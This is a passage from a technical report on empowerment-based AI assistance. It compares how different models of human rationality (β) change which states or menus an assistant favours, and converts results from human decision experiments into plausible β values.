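| Goal-driven estimate and success rate | 0.619 | 19% | 41.8% |
| Standard empowerment and success rate | 0.581 | 21% | not given |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken the agreement about the best state to a coin flip, which is a little harsh, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the top state only 2% of the time. When the measures disagree, the best state by one measure still tends to rank near the top by another. The state with the highest goal-driven estimate is, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for standard empowerment, or about second out of 50. The state with the highest success rate is, on average, at the 96.4th percentile for the goal-driven estimate, and it is in the top tenth in 88% of environments.

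These percentiles are ranks, not losses in bits. The first shows how much empowerment an assistant gives up by choosing on the goal-driven estimate, but a designer considering standard empowerment would want to know how much goal information the person loses. The earlier bounds limit that loss. No state's goal-driven estimate exceeds its own empowerment, and if the assistant chooses the state with the highest empowerment, the loss is at most the gap between that state's empowerment and its goal-driven estimate. The gap averages 0.088 bits over all states, but the most empowering state in an environment may not be typical. The bound holds at every β, but it is not much use at low β, where the gap is nearly as large as the empowerment itself.

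The researchers repeated the comparison with other problem sizes and noise levels, using 300 environments for each.

| Outcomes | Actions | α | τ, standard empowerment and goal-driven estimate (pairs in opposite order) | τ, goal-driven estimate and success rate (pairs in opposite order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.863 (7%) | 0.693 (15%) |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.754 (12%) | 0.617 (19%) |
| 8 | 12 | 1 | 0.700 (15%) | 0.556 (22%) |
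| 5 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.809 (10%) | 0.715 (14%) |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 0.746 (13%) | 0.569 (22%) |

For standard empowerment and the goal-driven estimate, the share of pairs in opposite order rises from 7% in the smallest problem to 15% in the largest. The number of outcomes and the number of actions grow together, so the results don't show which of them matters. Predictability has a smaller effect, with a share of 10% when actions are fairly predictable (α = 0.2) and 13% when they are close to random (α = 5). Everyday situations have far more than eight outcomes, so agreement there might be lower. However, the simulated problems are tables of random numbers, which everyday situations are not, so the trend may not carry over.

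Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the simulation also favours agreement in two ways. First, every outcome is a possible goal, so no state can score highly by offering influence over things that nobody wants, as the panel of seven irrelevant switches did. Second, each action does what the person expects. To show why the second matters, they describe an interface with two goals, where the person attains the chosen goal 90% of the time and otherwise gets a neutral failure. Its goal-driven estimate is 0.9 bits. If someone secretly swaps the two outcomes and the person keeps pressing the same buttons, the estimate is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. A person in the free-energy model whose utilities reflect the real wiring would switch buttons. The failure occurs only if the person has false beliefs about the buttons, which no value of β represents.

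### From a baseline to a sweep

All of this disagreement occurs at infinite β, so it is a baseline for any study that lowers β. Suppose a study found that standard empowerment and the goal-driven estimate at β = 3 gave different best states in half of all environments. Limited rationality might not be the main cause, since the two measures already give different best states 42% of the time for a perfect optimiser. Comparing each measure's ranking at a lower β with its own ranking at infinite β would isolate the effect of β. The penalised-capacity estimate can be compared directly with standard empowerment, because the two normally give the same ranking at infinite β.

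Extending the experiment would take little work, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have published their code and the only essential change would be to replace the best action for each goal with the free-energy policy. Results at low β would need careful interpretation. At β = 0, all states tie under the goal-driven estimate, so τ is undefined. Just above zero, the states have an order again, and it may differ greatly from the order at infinite β. But all the estimates are tiny there, so choosing the wrong state would lower estimated empowerment very little, however low τ is.

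Problems with several steps are harder, because a single β can describe more than one pattern of behaviour. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* shows that when a person can return to the same state, the equations for their behaviour can have up to three solutions. Suppose a person is trying a stiff lock that opens on 1% of tries, and they can't come back once they walk away. By habit, they would try again half the time. Another try is worth more if they are likely to keep trying after it fails, and the more it is worth, the more likely they are to keep trying. At β = 20, there are three solutions. The person makes each further try with a probability of 63%, 93% or almost 100%, and the lock eventually opens with a probability of 2%, 12% or almost 100%, respectively.

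The lock has three solutions for any β between about 7.4 and 29. The paper discusses starting from the single solution at β = 0 and following it as β increases, but expresses doubt that this always works. For the lock, that solution disappears near β = 29, where the chance of success jumps from about 4% to almost 100%. A study that varied β in such an environment could report a sudden reversal that depended on which solution its algorithm followed. The problem doesn't arise if no state can recur, which Heitzig and Potham assume in their later design. Their 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

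### Limiting how many plans a person keeps

Some simulations instead limit how many plans an agent can remember. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2009) place an agent on a grid where it can move north, south, east or west. The agent examines every sequence of a few moves but retains only a fixed number of these sequences. The paper calls this limit bandwidth and measures it in bits, so 4 bits allow 16 sequences.

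The procedure for choosing which sequences the agent retains starts with the distribution over sequences that achieves the channel capacity. It then applies the information bottleneck, a method that compresses one variable while preserving as much of its information about another as possible. Here the method sorts the sequences into as many groups as the bandwidth allows, so that knowing a sequence's group gives as much information as possible about where the agent ends up. The agent keeps one representative sequence from each group.

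In one example, the agent plans three moves ahead, and its 64 possible sequences end in 16 different cells. If it can keep 16 sequences, it keeps exactly one for each cell, so its empowerment stays at 4 bits. If it can keep only 12, it drops the four cells where the most sequences end. On an open grid, these are the cells next to the starting point. Nine of the 64 sequences end in each of them, whereas only one ends in each of the four cells three steps away in a straight line. In another example, the agent can keep 4 of 4,096 six-move sequences, and those it keeps all end in cells that no other sequence reaches.

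The free-energy and limited-bandwidth models of a decision-maker differ in which options disappear first. A person with a low β rarely reaches outcomes that take an unusual sequence, while an agent with a low bandwidth keeps those and forgets the easy ones. If all 64 sequences are equally habitual, 56% of habitual walks end next to the starting point and only 6% end in the four distant cells. Under the penalised-capacity estimate, the shares are 40% and 13% at β = 1, and they become equal, at 25% each, only as β goes to infinity. The free-energy model seems more plausible for people, since hardly anyone forgets how to reach a nearby cell while remembering a single route to a far corner.

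Noise changes which sequences are kept. When the agent plans four moves ahead, keeps four sequences and moves without error, those sequences may end close together, because the method requires only that they end in different cells. Anthony and colleagues then replaced each move with a random one 5% of the time. This made neighbouring destinations easy to confuse, and the method kept one sequence for each of the four surrounding rooms. In some of these sequences, the agent uses one move to push against the wall while passing through a doorway. It stays where it is, but the chance of ending that move in the wrong cell falls from 3.75% to 2.5%, because a random move into the opposite wall also leaves it in place.

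Anthony and colleagues say that their method selects actions and does not rank states, but we can work out the ranking it would imply. Without noise, if the agent keeps K sequences, a state's score is the logarithm of K or of the number of cells reachable from that state, whichever is smaller. This is the same hard ceiling as before, which can make states tie but cannot reverse their order.

When actions have noisy outcomes, a limit on how many actions a person can remember can reverse a ranking. A reliable switch gives 1 bit. A panel of eight buttons, each of which lights its own lamp 70% of the time and otherwise lights one of the eight lamps at random, has a capacity of 1.43 bits. But someone who can remember only two of the buttons gets 0.56 bits from the panel, and someone who remembers three gets 0.85 bits. The panel overtakes the switch only when the person remembers at least four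 buttons, which give 1.04 bits.

### Planning further ahead

Later work on the same method might have tested several bandwidths on one problem, but it did not. Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, applies it to games based on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Pac-Man, a chase through a maze. The agent keeps two sequences in the simpler box puzzle, four in the harder one and a single sequence in the maze. The thesis leaves the choice of bandwidth unexplored. (It also lists a β of 3 among its settings, but this β controls the trade-off within the information bottleneck and has nothing to do with the inverse temperature.)

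The thesis does vary how far ahead the agent looks. The agent plans a few moves exactly, then roughly forecasts its options over some further moves. In the simpler puzzle, a box blocks the only door, and the agent plans four moves. With a forecast of three further moves, about 95% of its chosen sequences push the box either through the door or to one side of it. With a forecast of five, 93% leave the box in place and end with the agent standing below it. From there the agent can still push the box to either side, and it can reach 38 different states, compared with 31 if it clears the door immediately. A longer horizon therefore reverses the order of two end states, even though the agent's accuracy and habits are unchanged.

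Anthony found something similar in a gambling problem, where a player with a 40% chance of winning each bet tries to reach a balance of 16. When the agent forecast its options two bets beyond the current one, it chose an optimal bet for 9 of the 15 possible starting balances. With three bets, it matched a known optimal strategy at every balance. These agents were artificial, but people also differ in how far ahead they plan. Varying β while keeping the horizon fixed would not reveal reversals of this kind, and a study that varied both would have to report the effects of each separately.

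In another of the thesis's tests, an agent standing on a wall can drop into a room on either side. When the rooms are identical, it chooses each about half the time. Anthony then made the controls in the eastern room unreliable, with a 50% chance in each run that every direction would lead somewhere else. The agent chose the western room in all 1,000 runs. An agent using a simpler method, which counted only the cells within reach, chose almost as before, because it could still reach as many cells. Unpredictability alone can therefore decide which of two otherwise identical rooms an agent using standard empowerment chooses. Whether a person's own unpredictability would have the same effect depends on how it differs between the rooms. The test doesn't cover this, because its agents make no errors of their own.

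### Simulated assistants

The studies above score states or plans for an agent acting alone. A few others simulate an assistant and the person it is supposed to help. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* places a robot and a simulated human in a gridworld with a locked door that the human cannot open. The robot treats every open cell as a possible goal of the human and tries to raise the human's individual power. It first learns how the human would act for each possible goal, then learns which of its own actions leave the human with the most power over time.

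In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told where the human wanted to go. This is a good demonstration that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, and the agreement across runs shows that the learning is stable. But the runs differed only in their random seeds. They all used the same map and parameters, including ζ = 2, so they can't show whether the robot would behave differently for a more or less rational human (a higher or lower β). The paper gives an inverse temperature for the robot, which rises to 5 during training, but none for the human, whose random exploration falls to 10%.

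The task would also be a weak test of a reversal, because opening the door gives the human access to more cells, and an assistant that maximised standard empowerment would presumably open it too. A better test would include a choice on which the measures disagree. The same paper's formula for menus suggests one, since extra options can reduce the power of someone with a low β when ζ = 2. If a human who moves almost at random had a few useful places nearby, an open door might make them less likely to reach any of those places. The robot might then leave it locked, and varying β would show where its decision changed.

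Other studies build an assumption about rationality into the measurement. An early example is *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020). As Heitzig and Potham describe it, the paper used the variance of the final states that the person would reach under a random policy, rather than the channel capacity. That amounts to assuming β = 0 with a uniform default policy, the opposite extreme from standard empowerment. Such a measure can miss an option that random behaviour rarely finds, like the useful button among 101. Two assistants described as maximising empowerment may therefore be based on opposite assumptions about the same person.

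*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds a bystander whom the assistant is not trying to help. Its gridworlds contain walls and boxes, and an assistant that moves boxes to help its user may block the bystander's path. The researchers compare the bystander's effective empowerment under the trained assistant with that under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm.

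These rates depend on how the simulated people behave. To isolate the effect of the assistant, the study holds the policies of the user and the bystander fixed, so they pursue their goals without adapting to the assistant. It counts an environment as disempowering if the bystander's score falls at all. A different model of the bystander could reverse which of two assistant policies gives the bystander the higher score. Someone who often wanders off course might lose more from a blocked corridor than someone who plans a detour, or might lose less because they rarely used the corridor. Repeating the comparison at several values of β would show how much of the range from 27% to 96% is due to the assistants and how much the assumed rationality could add. The size of each loss would also be useful, since a fall of 0.01 bits counts the same as a fall of 2 bits.

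Earlier research on inferring people's preferences addressed this question and offers a design to copy. In 2023, Ghosal and colleagues studied how the assumed level of human rationality affects the rewards that a system learns from several types of feedback. Chan and colleagues similarly simulated people of one kind, had an observer assume another, and measured the harm from the mismatch. Some of their observers mistook a systematic bias for random noise. For empowerment, the equivalent would be a table with the assumed β in the rows, the actual β in the columns and the person's average loss in each cell. The table needs to cover only the values of β that people plausibly have, which experiments with people would have to establish.

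## Measurements of people: which values of β are plausible

Experiments with people usually report accuracy, bits per decision, or a β fitted to points or money. They seldom use the scale in this report, where reaching a goal is worth 1 and missing it 0. Converted to that scale, their results suggest β values from about 0.5, for the weakest performers in a keyboard task, to about 6, for practised people pointing at targets. Most of the crossing points found for model assistants lie within this range.

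### From accuracy to β

If k options are equally habitual and only one attains the goal, solving the earlier formula for success on a menu gives

β = ln[p(k − 1)/(1 − p)],

where p is the share of choices that are right.

| Accuracy | β with 2 options | β with 4 options | β with 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.8 |

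The same accuracy therefore corresponds to different values of β depending on the number of options. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a β of 2.2 with two options and 4.4 with ten.

Habits change the conversion too. If the right option has a default probability of d, an accuracy of p implies β = ln[p(1 − d)/((1 − p)d)]. Accuracy of 90% then implies a β of 2.2 if the person would pick the right option half the time by habit, and 6.8 if they would do so 1% of the time. Many experiments also give rewards by chance, so that the right key earns a reward 75% of the time and a wrong key 25%. If the person's goal is the reward, the two keys differ in utility by only 0.5, and the β in the table has to be doubled.

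Averaging across people can also give a misleading β. If half of a group gets 99% of two-way choices right and the other half gets 60%, the average accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to a β of 1.4, but nobody in the group has that β.

### Puzzles, targets and keys

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, fitted the free-energy policy directly. They gave 30 people logic puzzles disguised as patterns of black and white circles. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, one of them correct, and disappeared after 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. The fitted β rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time allowed and varied little between people. With less time, people tended more towards the answers they gave most often. A model without a default policy fitted worse, with an average error of 0.050 bits, compared with 0.035 for the free-energy policy.

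The fitted values can't be used here because the researchers fixed the scale by setting β to 1 for a time of one second. But one of the experiment's rules allows a rough estimate of β. Anyone who failed more than 6 of the 19 puzzles in a block had to repeat it, so people got at least 68% right in the blocks that counted. With eight equally habitual answers, that corresponds to a β of at least 2.7, averaged over the three time limits. Because the rule screened out worse performances, this is weak evidence about how low people's β can be.

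One puzzle was the most common puzzle with its colours swapped, and people had not practised it. They did not learn its solution, and the model's estimated utilities for its eight answers were nearly equal. In the model this is a lack of knowledge, so a higher β would hardly improve their answers. The same problem may arise when an assistant adds an unfamiliar button to a panel, even if the person chooses carefully among the old buttons.

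Pointing at targets comes closer to the 0-to-1 scale, because a movement either hits or misses. In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (Schach, Gottwald and Braun, 2018), ten people moved a handle to one of four overlapping targets as soon as it lit up. They started moving after 154 milliseconds on average under a tight time limit and 202 milliseconds under a looser one. The end points of their movements carried 1.42 and 1.56 bits respectively, out of a possible 2, about which target had lit up. Much of the loss came from imprecise movement. Counting only which target the person reached, and ignoring misses, gives 1.91 and 1.95 bits. This is consistent with about 99% accuracy and a β near 6.

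These people had practised for thousands of trials, and the task required no thought. Learning which key goes with which picture is harder. *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) reports four experiments on this kind of learning, with 97, 99, 153 and 119 people. Average policy complexity, the mutual information between the picture and the key pressed, was below 1 bit in every condition. With four pictures and four keys, 1 bit allows an accuracy of at most 81%, so β is at most 2.6 if pressing the right key is worth 1. In the experiment that paid out with probabilities of 75% and 25%, β is at most 5.1 if the goal is the reward rather than pressing the right key.

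One of the experiments helps show which of these utilities describes people better, because it varied the prize. A correct key usually earned 2.5 cents in one block and 0.025 cents in the other, while a wrong key earned 0.024 cents in both. The expected gain from choosing correctly was therefore nearly 2,500 times larger in the high-prize block. If people had a fixed β for each cent earned, they would have acted almost entirely out of habit in the low-prize block. They did use less information there, but far more than this predicts, and Liu and colleagues had to assume that people valued being correct for its own sake. This supports measuring utility by success, as the empowerment estimates do, although the size of the prize also had some effect.

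The lowest values come from *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025). The 75 participants saw one of six pictures and had half a second, one second or two seconds to press one of seven keys. Six keys each earned 1 point for one picture and lost 0.18 points for the others. The seventh always earned 0.2 points. Thirteen people averaged 0.15 points or less, so they would have done better by pressing the seventh key every time. If we assume a uniform default and ignore missed deadlines, an average of 0.15 points corresponds to a β of about 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. Some of these people may simply have misremembered which key went with which picture, and the researchers' simulations support this explanation.

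| Study | People | Options | Result | Converted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Gershman | Lowest 13 of 75 | 7 | 0.15 points or less per trial | 0.6 or less |
| Liu and colleagues | 97 | 4 | Below 1 bit of a possible 2 | At most 2.6 (right key) or 5.1 (reward) |
| Ortega and Stocker | 30 | 8 | At least 68% right | At least 2.7 |
| Schach and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 1.91 to 1.95 bits of a possible 2 | About 6 |

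The wide range, from 0.5 to 6, reflects differences between tasks at least as much as differences between people. The samples were also not representative, since Liu and Gershman excluded 26 of their 101 recruits for missing too many deadlines. All of the tasks had immediate feedback and a known right answer, and people may well decide less reliably when choosing a pension or a medical treatment.

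### What time pressure does

An assistant could treat hurry as a fall in β, and several experiments support this. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) asked 200 people to learn which of three keys went with each of three pictures. In one task, two pictures shared a key. When the time limit fell from two seconds to one, policy complexity fell, and people pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, where it was wrong. The other kinds of error that Lai and Gershman checked did not become more frequent. A free-energy person's errors would change in the same way as β falls.

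In another task, some pictures had two correct keys, both of which always earned the reward. People preferred the one that was also correct for the other pictures. The default in the free-energy policy likewise determines the choice between equally good actions. In Lai and Gershman's model, however, the default is the person's own average behaviour in the task rather than something fixed in advance. Schach and colleagues also found that habits adapt. When some targets became more frequent, people's movements became more precise for those targets than for rare ones. If an assistant rewires a panel, people's old habits may therefore not last, and a crossing point calculated from them may hold only for a while.

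*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports a similar pattern in 99 people, who followed value less closely and repeated past choices more often under time pressure. Liu and Gershman found that the effect of a deadline on policy complexity varied widely across people, with a standard deviation of about half the average effect. A single adjustment for time pressure would therefore be far too large for some people and too small for others.

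Time pressure can also change how people decide. In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun, 2022), people sorted patterns of several symbols into two classes. They weighed several features of a pattern when they had plenty of time, but relied mostly on one when they were hurried. Someone who relies on one feature makes systematic mistakes on patterns where that feature is misleading. An assistant that explains these mistakes by a lower β, while assuming that the person still weighs every feature, will predict errors on the wrong patterns.

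### Ten bits per second

One could use a general limit on human information processing instead of measurements from individual tasks. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. For instance, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and English text carries only about 1 bit per character because much of it is predictable. Their survey gives about 5 bits per second for choosing a response to a signal, 7 for expert Tetris and 18 for memorising a deck of cards.

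*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) notes that the figure is contested. Zheng and Meister's own table includes rates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates only 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the ability to select what to attend to. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the findings for conscious tasks but expects much higher rates if unconscious processes such as walking are included, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

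Even an exact rate would not determine β, because β also depends on how long the person takes to choose. Suppose someone chooses among ten equally habitual options and devotes 10 bits per second to the choice.

| Time taken (seconds) | Information (bits) | Accuracy | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 58% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 81% | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 97% | 5.5 |
| 0.33 | 3.32 | 100% | ∞ |

The person passes through most of the plausible range of β and becomes a perfect optimiser within a third of a second. At 3.5 bits per second, this would take about three times as long, but still under a second. If information rates were the only limit, nearly everyone would choose perfectly from a short list of options. In practice, people also forget, misunderstand the options or stop before they have to.

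The rate itself is somewhat ambiguous. In the pointing experiment, people transmitted 1.42 bits in 154 milliseconds, or about 9 bits per second. But the additional 48 milliseconds under the looser limit added only 0.14 bits, or 3 bits per second, which Schach and colleagues report as the information rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) points out that existing estimates come from people who use their natural bodies and a fixed interface. An assistant that relabels buttons or rearranges a menu changes the interface, so it may change the rate too.

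### Does one β carry over to a longer menu?

The menu formulas assume that a person's β stays the same when options are added. A person with a β of 2.2 would then be right 90% of the time with two options but only 50% of the time with ten. It is at least as plausible that the person uses the same amount of information for each decision, or that they take longer and keep the same accuracy.

The difference matters for an assistant deciding whether to offer a person five options or twenty. Suppose it has seen the person choose correctly from five options 80% of the time, which corresponds to a β of 2.8 and a goal-driven estimate of 1.20 bits.

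| What stays the same | Accuracy with twenty | β with twenty | Goal-driven estimate with twenty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 46% | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| Information per decision | 50% | 2.9 | 1.20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 4.3 | 2.75 |

If β stays the same across menus, the assistant should offer five options. If information stays the same, the two menus are equally good, and if accuracy stays the same, twenty options are much better. An assistant could therefore measure β perfectly on one menu and still choose the wrong menu to offer.

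The evidence suggests that people who can set their own pace keep their accuracy constant as the number of options grows. According to Hick's law, which dates from the 1950s and which Schach and colleagues discuss, response time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. The law holds mainly when people keep their accuracy constant and choose their own speed. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 5 bits per second for such tasks, the 1.55 additional bits in the last row would take about a third of a second. If the person can spare that time, the argument for the shorter menu no longer holds.

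Memory tasks give different results. Lai and Gershman cite their earlier finding that policy complexity stayed roughly constant as the number of pictures grew, as if people divided a fixed resource among more pictures. Liu and colleagues found that policy complexity rose when the number of pictures increased from two to six, and again from six to seven. A rise alone doesn't rule out a constant β. If the right key is always e² times as likely as each wrong one, policy complexity grows from 0.47 bits with two pictures and two keys to 0.67 bits with six of each.

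Their comparison of penalty models is more informative. A constant β means that every bit carries the same penalty. In all four experiments, a model in which each additional bit carried a larger penalty predicted behaviour better. Under that model, a person's effective β falls as a task demands more bits. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, but the result held across changes in pace, number of pictures and prize. Fang and Sims go further and report that a model based on policy complexity fails to explain why people learn less efficiently when they have more pictures to remember.

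These memory experiments don't quite test how people choose from a labelled menu, because they varied the number of pictures to remember, sometimes together with the number of keys, and a labelled menu strains memory much less. A better experiment would give people a known goal, lengthen a labelled menu and record accuracy with and without a deadline. Until someone runs it, an assistant has reason to assume that β rises when people have time and stays constant or falls when they are rushed or have to remember what the options do.

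### Too much choice

Research on choice overload seems an obvious check on the prediction that people succeed less often with longer menus. In a well-known experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), 30% of shoppers at a tasting stand bought jam after seeing 6 varieties, compared with 3% after seeing 24. However, a meta-analysis of 50 experiments by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments.

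Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) disagreed. They analysed 99 observations and found a reliable effect once they accounted for the circumstances. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or they wanted to choose rather than browse. The two results are compatible if large menus harm people in some circumstances and help them in others, so the effects roughly cancel in a simple average.

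Neither meta-analysis is a good test of the model. The empowerment estimates depend on how often people get what they wanted, which is hard to observe when they have no clear preference. Most of the experiments instead recorded whether people bought something, how satisfied they were or whether they regretted their choice. A shopper who leaves without jam may have failed to find the right one or may have discovered that none was worth the price. Still, the circumstances that Chernev and colleagues identify suggest that an assistant shouldn't shorten menus for someone who knows exactly what they want.

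Liu and Gershman's task is smaller but has a right answer. Many people used fewer than seven keys, and they used even fewer under tight deadlines, so a uniform default over the whole menu does not describe them. The thirteen weakest performers used six or seven keys while paying little attention to the picture. They would have earned more points with a panel that had only the safe key, although it would have left them no choice.

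### Which crossing points fall inside the range

The crossing points for a person who pursues goals can be compared directly with the converted values.

| Choice | Measure | Crossing points |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone or offering two buttons | Individual power | 0.88 |
| Panel X or panel Y | Individual power | 0.94 and 4.7 |
| Two or three matching orders | Chance of success, discounted for delay | 0.2 and 1.9 |
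| Five or twenty options | Individual power | 2.4 |
| Five or twenty options | Goal-driven estimate | 3.1 to 3.2 |

All the values except 0.2 lie between 0.5 and 6. The assistant that takes a decision away from the person would do so only for someone near the bottom of the range, such as the thirteen weakest performers. The upper crossing point for the panels would matter for highly practised people. Only the choice between five and twenty options depends on values in the middle of the range, where an ordinary person could be on either side of the crossing point. The figures for matching orders hold only in the model with a fixed error rate.

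For menus, an assistant could measure how often a person chooses correctly instead of estimating β. The crossing points correspond to choosing correctly from five options 73% of the time under individual power and 85% of the time under the goal-driven estimate. If a person's accuracy fell between these figures, an assistant using individual power would offer twenty options, while one using the goal-driven estimate would offer five. This still assumes that β is the same for both menus.

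The penalised-capacity estimate has a different β, which these experiments do not measure because they reward people for correct answers and not for influence. Converting one β into the other requires knowing how much a person values influence itself. If one nat of influence is worth w to them, on the scale where attaining a goal is worth 1, then their β in the penalised-capacity estimate is w times their β for pursuing goals.

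Under this estimate, panel X overtakes panel Y at a β of about 1.18. Someone whose β for pursuing goals is 3 would exceed that value only if w were greater than 0.39. The threshold for w would be 0.20 at a β of 6 and 1.18 at a β of 1. In the last case, a nat of influence would have to be worth more than attaining a goal. An experiment could estimate w by offering people a choice between more control over an outcome and a better chance of getting what they want. Without such a measurement, even a precise β from a keyboard task doesn't show which panel should score higher under the penalised-capacity estimate.
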